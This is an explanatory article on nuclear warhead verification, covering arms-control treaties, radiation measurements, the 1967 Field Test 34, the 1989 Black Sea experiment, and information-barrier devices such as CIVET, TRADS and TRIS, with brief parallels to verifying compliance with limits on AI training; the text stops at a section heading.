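# Nuclear warhead verification and its lessons for verifying AI

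## How to prove a warhead is real without showing its design

Nuclear warhead verification means confirming that an object a state declares to be a nuclear warhead really is one. The warhead is the explosive device, not the missile or aircraft that carries it. Scientists have worked on the problem since the 1960s, mostly in the weapons laboratories of nuclear-armed countries. They have built equipment that can recognise a real warhead, but no arms control treaty has used it to confirm one. An inspector who examines a warhead closely enough to be sure it is real will usually also learn something about how to build it, which the owner will not allow.

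### What the treaties counted

The agreements that limited American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear forces dealt mainly with the vehicles that deliver warheads. The table draws on the history in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026). "National means" refers to satellites and the other intelligence that each state gathers on its own.

| Agreement (year of signature) | What it limited | How the parties checked |
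|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Construction of new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | National means only |
| SALT II (1979, never ratified) | 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 | National means only |
| INF Treaty (1987) | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspections and national means |
| START I (1991) | 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers, with 6,000 warheads attributed to them | Inspections, data exchange, monitoring of missile plants, national means |
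| SORT (2002) | 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads | No provisions of its own |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, plus missiles, bombers and launchers | Inspections, data exchange, notifications |

Mayhew and colleagues say the treaties focused on delivery vehicles because each side wanted assurance that the other could not destroy its ability to retaliate in one surprise attack. A warhead in a storage bunker can take no part in such an attack. Vehicles were also convenient to count because missile silos, submarines and bombers are large enough to see on satellite photographs. Negotiators could then agree on a rule for how many warheads to attribute to each type.

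New START came closest to counting the warheads themselves. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Verifying Baseline Declarations of Nuclear Warheads and Materials*, a 2014 study from a Washington non-profit, describes the procedure. The inspected side stated how many warheads were on each deployed missile. The inspectors picked a missile at random and counted the objects on it, treating each as a warhead unless the inspected side showed that it was not nuclear. Radiation detectors helped show this, and their readings could not reveal nuclear secrets when the object contained no nuclear material.

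So nobody had to prove that a warhead was real, and that kind of limit made such proof unnecessary. A state that wants to cheat on a ceiling will try to appear to have fewer warheads than it has. It gains nothing by mounting a dummy on a missile, because the dummy would count against the limit. A treaty that requires states to give up warheads reverses the incentive, because a cheating state would want to hand over a convincing fake for destruction and keep the real weapon.

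### The warheads outside the count

The United States and Russia declared a combined 2,893 deployed warheads in their last data exchanges under New START, which expired in February 2026, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026). The treaty did not limit or count strategic warheads in storage, tactical weapons (shorter-range arms meant for regional war) or retired warheads. In April 2014 the United States announced a stockpile of 4,804 warheads but declared only 1,585, about a third, as deployed under the treaty.

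American officials from very different administrations have wanted to close this gap. In 2012, President Obama spoke of reductions that would include "tactical weapons and warheads in reserve", a step he said the United States and Russia had never taken. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* reports that in February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, called Russia's lead in tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" and faulted New START for leaving them out.

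To verify a limit on such weapons, inspectors would have to enter storage sites, where warheads sit in closed containers and inspectors cannot count missiles or submarines instead. The Nuclear Threat Initiative considered whether the containers' location, arrangement and visible security might be enough evidence, and concluded that inspectors would probably also need measurements. Mistakes also matter more as arsenals shrink. Mayhew and colleagues point out that hiding a tenth of an arsenal matters far less when the arsenal has 4,000 warheads than when it has 100, and that after complete disarmament even one or two hidden warheads could have strategic consequences.

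### What radiation reveals

Modern warheads contain kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which has an unusually large share of the isotope uranium-235 (isotopes are variants of an element with different numbers of neutrons). Both materials emit gamma rays and neutrons that detectors can pick up through the casing from a few metres away. Warheads have other distinctive features, such as their high explosive, size and weight, but Mayhew and colleagues judge these insufficient to identify one, and most of the research has focused on radiation.

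Isotopes are the easiest to identify. Each emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector that separates energies finely can show which isotopes are present and, for plutonium, in roughly what proportions, which distinguishes weapons-grade material from other grades. Mass is harder to measure, but an analyst can estimate the mass of plutonium from the number and timing of the neutrons it emits, combined with the isotopic proportions. For shape, the usual proposal is to send a beam of neutrons through the object and record the shadow it casts, as in an X-ray. Uranium often requires an outside radiation source too, because modest shielding absorbs its weak gamma rays.

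The parts around a warhead's nuclear core distort all of these measurements by absorbing and scattering radiation on its way out, and the inspector does not know exactly what those parts are. *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* (Göttsche and Kirchner, 2014) surveys how well the available techniques characterise an item whose configuration the inspector only partly knows. The distortion may allow someone to deceive the inspector by imitating a warhead with other radioactive material. It also carries information about the layout of the materials, so a detailed recording could expose the inspected country's design by helping a skilled analyst reconstruct the interior.

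### Why the owner keeps the design secret

States keep warhead designs secret partly to protect their deterrents. Kowitt and colleagues list the kinds of knowledge at risk, including how much explosive yield a weapon delivers for its mass and how its designers made it small. A rival with this knowledge could model the weapons more accurately, and the owner might lose confidence in its deterrent. The same knowledge could help a state or group without nuclear weapons build one sooner.

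National law is also an obstacle. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a category of secrets called Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry, this covers "all information concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified it. Yan and Glaser note in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that the United States has declassified the statement that, hypothetically, four kilograms of plutonium are enough for one nuclear explosive device. But the amount in any actual warhead remains classified, so an American official cannot simply let a foreign inspector read the figure off a screen.

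Under Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, in force since 1970, the recognised nuclear-weapon states undertake "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a state without nuclear weapons to acquire them. Careless disclosure during an inspection could breach that duty, even between friendly governments. The article bears most directly on inspections that include people from states without nuclear weapons. Between the United States and Russia, the older worry about rivalry matters more.

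States sometimes share secrets to make verification possible. Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged the locations of deployed warheads, down to satellite-navigation coordinates, on a classified basis. The Nuclear Threat Initiative expects less resistance to sharing operational secrets like these than to sharing design secrets. It also urged governments to review whether they could show a treaty partner some of what they classify, since doing so would make the technical problem much simpler. Most proposed methods are based on the assumption that governments will not share design secrets.

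### Three demands on any method

In a warhead inspection, the host is the state that owns the warhead and wants to protect its design, and the inspector is the party that must be convinced the warhead is genuine. The host might present a hoax object, which could be something that was never a warhead or a real warhead from which the host has secretly removed some of the plutonium.

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, takes two of its requirements from cryptography. Completeness means that a genuine item passes with high probability, and soundness means that a false item fails with high probability, whatever the host does to deceive the inspector. The inspection must also preserve secrecy by revealing nothing sensitive about the design. Soundness matters mainly to the inspector and secrecy mainly to the host, but completeness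 matters to both, because a genuine warhead that failed the test would look like an attempt to cheat and could wreck the treaty.

An inspection must accept real warheads, reject hoaxes and keep the warhead's design secret. Any two of these demands are easy to meet without the third. Suppose the host presents a sealed steel container and declares that it holds a warhead. If the inspector opens it and takes the contents apart, a real warhead will pass and a hoax will fail, but the inspector will learn the design. A full neutron radiograph of the closed container would reveal nearly as much, which is why Glaser and colleagues regard open access to such an image as unacceptable in an inspection. The inspector could instead use a simple counter and accept any container that gives off radiation. This protects the design and passes every real warhead, but it also passes any box with a suitable radioactive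 source inside. Rejecting every container would protect the design and defeat every hoax, but it would also reject the real warheads.

As a compromise, the parties might agree that the container passes if some measured quantity, such as the mass of plutonium, falls within a stated range. Mayhew and colleagues point out that a narrow range reveals too much about the weapon, while a wide one makes the test easier to fool.

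An inspector limited to yes-or-no questions can still learn secret details of a warhead by asking enough of them. If the plutonium's mass is between zero and ten kilograms, for example, the inspector can narrow it down to about ten grams by asking ten times whether it exceeds a well-chosen figure. The parties therefore have to agree on a few questions in advance, but then, as Glaser and colleagues observe, the host knows exactly which diversions of material will go undetected. Many schemes use an information barrier, a machine that takes the secret measurement and shows the inspector only pass or fail, but the inspector then has to trust the machine.

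### The warheads that nobody declares

The methods described so far test only objects that the host chooses to present. If a host owns 1,200 warheads but declares only 1,000, inspectors with a perfect test could confirm all 1,000 and watch the host dismantle them, and the host would still have 200 hidden warheads.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative sets this out as simple bookkeeping. At any later time $t$, the number of warheads that a state really has is

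$$N_{\text{total}}(t) = N_{\text{declared}} - N_{\text{dismantled}}(t) + N_{\text{hidden}} + N_{\text{secretly built}}(t)$$

where the declared and hidden stocks are those at the start of the agreement. Warhead confirmation bears on the first two terms. It ensures that the items on the list are warheads, and that the host has not padded the number dismantled with fakes. That is worth having, because otherwise a state could appear to disarm while giving up nothing. The last two terms lie out of its reach.

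Statistics can make the checking of a list cheaper, but they cannot extend it to items off the list. Take a declared stock of $N$ items, of which a fraction $p$ are fakes. To have a probability of $1-\beta$ of catching at least one fake, the inspector needs to test about

$$n = N\left(1 - \beta^{1/(pN)}\right)$$

items chosen at random. With 1,000 declared warheads, ten of them fake, and a required probability of 95 percent, that comes to 259 tests. (The formula assumes that the test always recognises a fake.) The 200 warheads in the hidden bunker could never turn up in the sample.

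Finding hidden items calls for different evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, had concentrated its inspections in Iraq on declared material at declared sites. The discovery of a clandestine weapons programme there in 1991 led the agency's member states to widen its powers. In the same decade, the IAEA used "any time, anywhere" access in South Africa, which had given up its weapons voluntarily, to reconstruct what the weapons programme had done. For the larger arsenals, the Nuclear Threat Initiative suggests comparing production records with warhead serial numbers and old intelligence, and even dating the records' paper and ink. It concedes that no single approach could rule out a small hidden stockpile.

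People who design checks on AI have begun to study this record because they face a similar problem. A company or government might want to show a rival that it trained an AI model within agreed limits, but the most direct proof would be to hand over the model and the data and code behind it, which are what it most wants to protect. An undeclared computing centre would pose the same problem as a hidden bunker. Warhead researchers have also borrowed from computer science. Glaser and colleagues adapted the zero-knowledge proof to physical objects. This is a cryptographic procedure that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing anything else.

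## Early tests on real warheads and what inspectors learned

In 1967 the United States rehearsed a warhead inspection on its own weapons in an exercise called Field Test 34, with American officers acting as foreign inspectors. The organisers counted how often the inspectors told real weapons from fakes and how many secrets the inspection exposed.

### Field Test 34

The test grew out of an American offer at the Geneva disarmament talks to transfer 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium-235 to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union transferred 40,000. Soviet negotiators objected that this was not disarmament, so in September 1965 the United States proposed that both sides obtain the material by destroying weapons in front of inspectors. A programme called Cloud Gap was given the job of finding out what secrets such a demonstration would reveal. According to the Federation of American Scientists'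 *Project CLOUD GAP*, a collection of declassified records, the Defense Department and the government's arms control agency ran the programme jointly from 1963 to test whether possible disarmament measures were technically feasible.

*Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), the final report by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, describes how 40 weapons due for retirement and 32 hoax objects went through four plants between June and October 1967. The inspectors examined them at Pantex in Texas, where workers then took them apart out of the inspectors' sight. Plutonium went to Rocky Flats in Colorado, uranium to Oak Ridge in Tennessee and most of the remaining parts to Paducah in Kentucky, and the inspectors followed. The 26 inspectors worked in teams of two or four, and all had some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry.

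Every fake contained some real nuclear material. The crudest was a practice bomb with a plutonium ball packed in foam in its nose, and an inspector could tell it was fake by looking through an access door. The best was the warhead section of a Hawk missile, rebuilt to resemble an advanced fission warhead, and the planners expected it to pass every inspection. Inspectors had to call an object real unless they could give a reason to doubt it.

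The teams worked at four levels of access, each adding to the one above it in the table. The classified items cover the whole exercise, including plant tours. The last column shows the average score that anonymous weapons experts later gave for the information's value to a foreign country.

| Access to the weapon | Correct calls, all objects | Real weapons | Fakes | Classified items exposed | Value score |
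|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside only: size, weight, visible features | 48% | 85% | 3% | 34 | 8.6 |
| Open access doors, Geiger counter | 68% | 90% | 40% | 41 | 18.1 |
| Neutron counter, gamma-ray spectrometer, camera | 75% | 92% | 53% | 60 | 27.4 |
| X-ray plates | 80% | 95% | 62% | 112 | 97.2 |

Ten of the eighteen objects in each batch were real, so an inspector who called everything real would have been right 56 percent of the time. Inspectors with outside-only access, who could look at the casing and weigh it, did worse because they missed nearly all the fakes and also rejected some genuine weapons.

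X-rays nearly doubled the number of secrets exposed, from 60 to 112, but raised the average score by only five points. Even that gain is doubtful, because two-man teams improved from 61 to 83 percent with X-rays while four-man teams fell from 89 to 78 percent. Heavy shielding hid the interior of some weapons, and in others the images of many components overlapped. No team at any level identified all eighteen objects in a batch.

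Inspectors could learn many of the secrets without seeing inside the weapon. They could work out the frequency of one weapon's radar fuze by measuring the antenna on its casing. They deduced the dimensions of plutonium cores from empty shipping containers, which were unclassified on their own. One team picked up a speck of radioactive material in a work area that staff had cleaned to the normal standard, and analyzing it revealed another secret.

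The organisers had not tried to hide any of this, since they wanted to know what would leak. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that a purpose-built plant, with universal tools, masked casings and blended uranium, would cut the number of exposed items from 34 to 1 for outside-only access and from 60 to 5 for radiation instruments. With X-rays, 59 items would still be exposed, because the images themselves reveal secrets of the weapon that a better plant cannot hide.

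But a count treats every secret as equal, and officials disagreed about which ones mattered. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission ran the weapons plants at the time. In its staff memorandum *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), the commission's disarmament adviser wrote that even a portable Geiger counter had revealed "extremely sensitive weapon design information", particularly for some thermonuclear weapons. The experts who scored the information gave the location of radioactive material one of the lowest scores, apparently because they assumed that foreign governments already knew it. If the commission's staff were right, the host could not safely let an inspector use even a simple radiation detector.

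The inspectors could have been certain only by watching the weapons being disassembled, which they never did. After the field work, five teams from the weapons laboratories judged the same objects on paper. With the X-ray information they got 79 percent right, about the same as the officers. With full details of the disassembly they got everything right, but the experts scored the information at that level at 445, more than four times the score for X-rays. Even then, some of the laboratory staff were only 99 percent sure that the weapons would explode with full force. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's staff thought that only firing the devices could settle the question. They had also doubted from the start that the test was worthwhile, because the government had decided that it did not matter whether real weapons were destroyed as long as the agreed uranium and plutonium were transferred.

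The officers did far worse when they checked that material. They analysed samples in laboratories that the host controlled, and the plant staff cheated on 187 of the operations, for example by remotely adjusting an instrument so that it overstated the share of uranium-235 by 2 percent. Inspectors caught seven of these attempts, mostly because equipment failed or a technician made a mistake. In one case a technician mentioned in front of the inspectors that someone had changed a part the night before. Three professional scientists from the Oak Ridge contractor repeated the uranium analysis and caught none of the staff's twelve deceptions. The agency recommended that inspectors have complete control of any laboratory they rely on.

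Censors deleted passages from the declassified report behind these results, and the agency put the list of leaked secrets in a classified annex, so outsiders can see the totals but cannot judge the individual items. (The report's figures are also slightly inconsistent. Its summary gives 49 and 81 percent for the lowest and highest levels of access, while the detailed table gives 48 and 80.) The inspectors were Americans whose training included a refresher on American weapon designs, so foreign inspectors might have been easier to fool. Foreign inspectors might also have learned more, since the officers recorded on average only 56 percent of the classified items in front of them.

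### The Black Sea experiment

On 5 July 1989 the Soviet Navy let American scientists place a radiation detector on a launch tube aboard the cruiser *Slava*, near Yalta. The tube held a nuclear-armed cruise missile. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had arranged the visit with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Long-range cruise missiles at sea were holding up the START negotiations because the nuclear and conventional versions often look identical. Thomas Cochran, who led the American delegation, wrote that year that the US government had opposed the experiment.

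The two teams brought seven passive detectors, which recorded the warhead's radiation without sending a beam into it. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reports the results from the American germanium detector, which could tell isotopes apart. The detector sat on the tube directly above the warhead, about 73 centimetres from the warhead's centre, for a total of 24 minutes. It registered 393 counts per second there, compared with 36 on the empty tube next to it and 11 on the open deck.

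The spectrum contained the characteristic lines of uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The team calculated that a ten-minute measurement could have detected those lines from about four metres above the tube. The walls of the tube absorbed more of the gamma rays, so the range for uranium fell to 1.5 metres at the side. Simply counting gamma rays would have detected the warhead from a maximum of two to five metres away, because the natural background varied by a factor of two around the ship. A layer of tungsten inside the tube could have hidden the warhead, but an inspector could have found the tungsten by passing gamma rays through the tube.

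A Soviet helicopter did the same job from much farther away by looking for neutrons, which come mainly from the plutonium-240 that weapons plutonium contains as an impurity. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 1990) describes the system. The Kurchatov Institute in Moscow had developed it, and the Soviet Navy had already used it in 1978 and 1979 to detect nuclear weapons on American ships in the Mediterranean. On a pass about 30 metres from the *Slava*, the count beside the loaded launcher rose 6.9 per second above background, well over the detection threshold of 2.5. At about 76 metres the excess was 2.9, barely above the threshold of 2.7. Both detections took ten seconds or less. This was more a demonstration than a blind test, because the crew were looking for a single warhead whose position their own side knew.

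Fetter and colleagues tried to reconstruct the warhead's design from their data to see how much the gamma-ray spectrum revealed. They modelled the warhead as nested shells and adjusted the thicknesses until the predicted gamma rays matched the measured ones. The data ruled out the first layout they tried, but many others fitted equally well. The mass of plutonium could be from 3 to 6 kilograms, and the thickness of the explosive could vary by more than a factor of three. They concluded that passive measurements could not reveal sensitive design details, at least when taken from a few positions with counting times under an hour.

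That conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because the spectrum did reveal facts about the Soviet weapons industry, whether or not they count as facts about the design. It showed that about 96 percent of the plutonium was plutonium-239. It also contained signs of uranium-232, which does not occur naturally, so the team inferred that the Soviet Union had enriched uranium recovered from used reactor fuel. The Soviet side did not disclose the warhead's shape or size, so the team could not check its models against them. The team suggested that a government worried about leaks could use a detector that recorded only a few narrow bands of energy.

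The experiment also didn't test whether inspectors could spot a fake, which the officers in 1967 had failed to do. A container with a few kilograms of uranium-235 and plutonium-239 could have produced the same lines. In *Detecting Nuclear Warheads*, Fetter, Frolov and colleagues (1990) found that high-energy X-rays would reveal the dense core of any type of warhead, but X-rays had also been the most revealing measurement in Field Test 34.

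### The Department of Energy compares its options

By the mid-1990s the United States expected a third START treaty to cover the destruction of warheads, which might bring Russian inspectors to Pantex. A study group from the Department of Energy, its plants and its laboratories began work in autumn 1996 and wrote *Transparency and Verification Options* (1997), which was marked for official use only but is now public. The report describes no new inspection trial, and the group called its ratings of confidence and secrecy essentially subjective.

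The group identified ten things inspectors could do. They could receive declarations of what the plant would dismantle and when, make spot checks in the storage areas, and monitor those areas remotely. They could track warheads on the way to the dismantlement area and inside it, and track the nuclear components on the way back. They could also check everything entering or leaving a fenced-off part of the plant, search rooms for hidden components before and after dismantlement, watch the dismantlement, and monitor the disposal of the non-nuclear parts.

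The group built four options from these and rated each one twice. In the table, the rating before the slash assumes the two governments share only lesser secrets, such as the movements of weapons. The rating after it assumes they also share design secrets under a formal agreement.

| Option | Confidence in dismantlement | Risk of accidental disclosure | Cost of first inspection | Later cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
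| Monitor storage, and track warheads to and from the dismantlement area | Low / moderate | Low / low to moderate | $2.5 million | $0.12 million per inspection |
| Storage monitoring plus checks on everything crossing the fence | Moderate / high | Low to moderate / moderate | $12 million | $5.5 million a year |
| Storage monitoring plus tracking to the door of each room, with searches | Moderate / moderate to high | Moderate / moderate to high | $6.5 million | $0.2 million per inspection |
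| Tracking to each room plus watching the work directly or by camera | Moderate / high | High / high | $6.5 million | $0.2 million per inspection |

More intrusive inspection did not always give more confidence. If the governments kept their design secrets, watching the work gave only moderate confidence, no better than monitoring the perimeter, and raised the risk of disclosure to high. Perimeter monitoring did well on both confidence and disclosure risk, but it needed inspectors permanently on site, and the group expected Russia to refuse. The group thought Russia would most readily accept storage monitoring, which gave the least confidence. No option reached high confidence unless the governments shared design secrets.

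All these ratings assume that the object arriving at Pantex is a warhead. The Department of Energy found that this was much harder to establish. It might require an unbroken record of custody from a military base or missile and a measurement of the object's radiation. The group ruled out X-raying the container, even if the two governments had a legal agreement to share design secrets, because the image could expose advanced technology or weaknesses in weapons still in service. The Federation of American Scientists has pointed out that the study's review of earlier work omits Cloud Gap, so the group may well have reached this view of X-rays independently.

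By 1997, scientists could detect an unshielded warhead at close range without much trouble. Proving that an object was a warhead remained difficult, because the best methods for confirming that a weapon was real, X-rays and open disassembly, also revealed the most about its design. The study group suggested comparing the radiation from a warhead with a recording from an identical one and showing the inspector only whether they matched. That requires an information barrier, and the group had not yet worked out how the inspector could trust one.

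## Information barriers and the trouble of trusting the device

An information barrier is a combination of hardware, software and procedures that shows the inspector only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. It lets the two sides use very revealing measurements, but as Kowitt and colleagues point out, it moves the problem from the warhead to the machine. Both the host and the inspector have to be sure of what the machine does.

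In *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology*, Sastre (1988) of Brookhaven National Laboratory explained the idea with a deliberately unrealistic story. The host gives an impartial expert complete access to the object. The expert reports only yes or no, and then someone reliably erases the expert's memory of the visit. Sastre proposed replacing the expert with a computer, whose memory can actually be erased.

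### One measurement from start to finish

*Information Barriers* (Close, MacArthur and Nicholas, 2001) describes the steps for using the devices that American laboratories were building around 2000. The two sides begin in "open mode", with monitors connected to the equipment, and measure radioactive samples whose properties are not secret, so both can check that the readings are right. They then disconnect the monitors and close the enclosure, which puts the device in "secure mode", and the host brings in the container with the declared warhead or component.

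The detector records gamma rays or neutrons and passes its signal to a processor inside a shielded metal cabinet. The processor calculates a quantity such as the mass of plutonium and compares it with a non-secret threshold that the parties have agreed on. A green light comes on outside the cabinet if the object passes, and a red one if it fails. The computer then erases everything, including the raw data and the calculated mass. It prints nothing and uses only volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. A unit called the security watchdog powers every other part of the system and cuts that power if anyone breaches the enclosure during the measurement, so the data are lost. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* records that American scientists showed this shutdown to a Russian delegation.

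Close and colleagues preferred to measure as accurately as possible and hide the data from the inspector. The designers could have let the inspector see a cruder measurement instead, but that would give more false results.

The same principle had already protected commercial secrets. The Cascade Header Enrichment Monitor, an instrument from the early 1980s that the IAEA approved for inspections, checked whether the pipes in a uranium enrichment plant carried only low-enriched uranium. Its screen showed the inspector whether it had confirmed this, but not the actual enrichment. It stopped measuring as soon as it had enough data to decide, but for warheads Sastre wanted every measurement to last a fixed time, since an observer who timed it might otherwise learn something about the radiation.

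### The layers of protection

*Use of Information Barriers to Protect Classified Information* (MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues, 1998) recommended using several kinds of protection at once, so that no single failure would release a secret.

| Layer | Typical measures | What they prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Locks, cameras, seals that show tampering | Someone opening the device to read the data or change the parts |
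| Electronic | Metal shielding, filters on the power supply | Data escaping as radio signals or along the power cable |
| Software | Short programs that both sides have reviewed, little or no stored data | The display showing more than the agreed result, or data remaining after the inspection |
| Procedural | Written rules for everyone present, paired passwords, control of other detectors | People getting round the equipment |

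The procedural layer matters because an inspector with a private detector would not need to defeat the barrier. MacArthur and colleagues warned that even a film badge, which records its wearer's radiation dose, could serve as such a detector. Russian specialists who reviewed an American device wanted everyone to wear special clothing and pass through a metal detector, and guards to check eyeglasses, rings and hearing aids. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) contains the specialists' full list of precautions.

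An information barrier hides equipment faults as well as secrets. Langner, Landry and colleagues (2001) reported in *Attribute Measurement Systems Prototypes and Equipment in the United States* that they had learned from the demonstrations how hard it is to repair equipment behind a barrier. Error-checking circuits would help, but MacArthur and colleagues noted that each one adds another path through which secrets could leak. The two sides also have to agree in advance how often the device may reject a real warhead or accept a fake.

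Even if every layer works, the pass-or-fail result can reveal something about the item. Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues worked through an invented example in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*. A genuine item contains caesium-137 and either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88, and the host wants to hide which. The device counts gamma rays in one energy band and shows "valid" if the count is close to the average for the two genuine versions. When the device accepted counts within about 3.75 standard deviations of that average, its answer could convey nearly 0.8 bits of information about the second isotope, where one full bit would identify it.

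That figure is the worst case for the host, and it depends on what the inspector already believes. For example, an inspector who had narrowed the possibilities to a genuine item with cobalt or a fake with yttrium could conclude from a "valid" result that the item contained cobalt. A range narrower than one standard deviation leaked very little information, but at the example's count rates it would also reject genuine items more than a third of the time.

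### CIVET, TRADS and TRIS

Brookhaven turned Sastre's proposal into a prototype in the early 1990s and kept the name CIVET. It combined a germanium detector with a custom-built computer on a single circuit board. Four removable cards held all of the computer's memory. The first held the program. The second, supplied by the inspector's side, held a check code for every word of the program, and the computer stopped if a word did not match its code. The third, controlled by the host, was for a template, the recorded signature of a reference item already accepted as genuine. The fourth was working memory. The inspector saw only a go or no-go result. *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (Zuhoski, Indusi and Vanier, 1999) reports that American agencies used CIVET on warheads and warhead components in several exercises and demonstrations.

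Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, developed the Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) for the expected START III treaty and tested it at Pantex in 1999. The system checked two attributes, which are agreed yes-or-no properties. The mass of plutonium had to exceed a declared threshold, and the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 had to be low enough for weapons-grade material. A germanium detector stood one metre from the object for ten minutes, and a hand-held display showed "yes", "no" or "failure".

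To estimate mass from gamma rays, TRADS had to allow for the unknown materials around the plutonium. For gamma rays of energy $E$ that pass straight through, the intensity that comes out is

$$I = I_0(A)\,e^{-\mu(E,Z)\,x}$$

where $A$ is the activity of the source, $\mu$ measures how strongly the material absorbs gamma rays, $Z$ is the material's effective atomic number and $x$ is its mass per unit area. There are three unknowns ($A$, $Z$ and $x$), so measurements at three energies ought to be enough. Mitchell and Tolk (2000), in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System*, found that in most cases they could not measure the intensities precisely enough. They added a second clue. Some gamma rays lose a little energy by scattering on the way out, and the number that do so indicates how much material is in the way. TRADS then calculated the smallest quantity of plutonium that could have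 produced the whole spectrum.

The method worked well on thin plutonium. For a plate 2.3 millimetres thick containing 375 grams of plutonium-239, the estimate was about 330 grams, and putting lead in front of it made little difference. But for a solid ball containing 2,230 grams, the estimate was only 290 grams, because the outer plutonium absorbed the gamma rays from the inside. Mitchell and Tolk called such errors the method's greatest weakness. A threshold low enough to pass the ball would also pass the plate, which contains a sixth as much plutonium-239, so a host could remove most of the material from a thick component and still get a "yes".

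Sandia's next device, the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), avoided estimating mass by comparing each item with a template. Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001), in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, used a sodium iodide detector, which separates energies much less finely than germanium. TRIS sorted the gamma rays into 17 energy groups and calculated how far the pattern differed from the template, after allowing for chance and for normal variation between items. It then told the inspector only whether the item matched. (Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, put the number of groups at 16. One group in a later Sandia list combines two separate energy ranges, which may explain the difference.)

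TRIS had two identical computers inside a welded steel case, separated by a steel plate nearly a centimetre thick. The "red" computer handled the secret data, and the "black" one ran the keypad and display. They communicated by light through pinholes in the plate. Once secret data were present, they could exchange only numbered codes, and the black computer showed a fixed message for each code. TRADS divided its processor in the same way.

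The laboratories tested the measurement methods on real weapons. *Template Measurement Approach* (Tewell, 2014) summarises a demonstration at Pantex that included CIVET and the Radiation Inspection System (RIS), the forerunner of TRIS. The equipment clearly distinguished different types of weapon and component, but it could rarely tell one item from another of the same type. That is good enough for a treaty that only requires a warhead to be of the declared type. But RIS ran on a laptop and had no protection against tampering, so its success did little to show whether a foreign inspector could have trusted the result.

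### The problem of who holds the device last

An information barrier has to satisfy both the host and the inspector. The host needs certification, the assurance that the device will not leak secrets. The inspector needs equipment authentication, the assurance that it works as designed and shows genuine results. Either assurance requires experts to examine the device closely, which gives them a chance to alter it. A host who has the device last could make its green light come on for a fake warhead, and an inspector who has it last could add a transmitter or a hidden memory.

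The Russian specialists who studied CIVET listed such tricks. Someone could disguise a memory chip as an ordinary capacitor, or hide a battery to keep it running. The host could irradiate the detector through the wall, floor or ceiling. A doctored program could behave normally in every test and give a false result only when the detector picked up a radioactive label on the object. The specialists approved of CIVET's simple hardware and its lack of an operating system, but noted that it relied on commercial software libraries for which they had no description.

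Sastre had tried to solve the custody problem by comparing what each side stood to lose. If the host cheats and the inspector finds out a few days later, the inspector's country has miscounted a few warheads in the meantime, but the host can never recover a leaked design secret. So the host should have the device before the measurement, check it for hidden transmitters and bring it to the site. Both sides then watch the measurement and seal the device in a shipping container. The inspector takes it home, dismantles it, and accepts the result only if there is no sign of tampering. To get away with cheating, the host would have to remove the evidence while inspectors were watching.

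Ten years later, MacArthur and colleagues described an obstacle to this plan. Both sides can examine every part of the equipment before the first inspection. But once the detector and processor have measured a secret object, they become classified too, and may stay classified after the object has gone. Even the manufacturer's technicians would probably not be allowed to repair them, so the host is unlikely to let a rival take them home. MacArthur and colleagues wanted as many parts as possible to return to unclassified status, but doubted that a whole system could.

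Sandia designed TRIS on the assumption that protecting the host's secrets takes priority and that the host must therefore supply the equipment. Seager and colleagues acknowledged that this made the inspector's position harder than under the INF and START treaties, whose inspectors brought their own radiation detectors. The team provided two checks that did not require opening the case.

A scanner checked the device's steel case by passing weak electric currents through it. The crystals in a weld form a random pattern, so the scan could identify a particular case and show whether anyone had made a hole in it. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) shows scans of a test case before and after technicians drilled holes, the smallest about 1.6 millimetres wide, and plugged or welded them shut. An inspection took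 about ten minutes. In 2007 Sandia was still studying why repeated scans were not exactly the same.

The second check was on the software. The inspector typed in a number, and the device combined it with all of its stored programs to calculate a short value called a hash. Changing a program would almost certainly change the hash, so the inspector could compare the result with one from an identical device known to be good. But the suspect device calculated its own hash, so a host that had altered the hardware could keep a clean copy of the program for the calculation and run a different one during the measurement. Sandia also found more ordinary gaps, and *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* lists two. The unit that sorted the detector's signals sat outside the protected case, and it contained a programmable chip with data that the software check did not cover.

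Inspectors can also test a device by feeding it artificial signals. Langner and colleagues described a simulator that imitates the pulses from a neutron detector, so inspectors need not depend on the host's samples. The early version could not imitate a large quantity of plutonium. Even a better simulator would show only how the device responds to the signals inspectors think to try.

### Why a chip can always hide something

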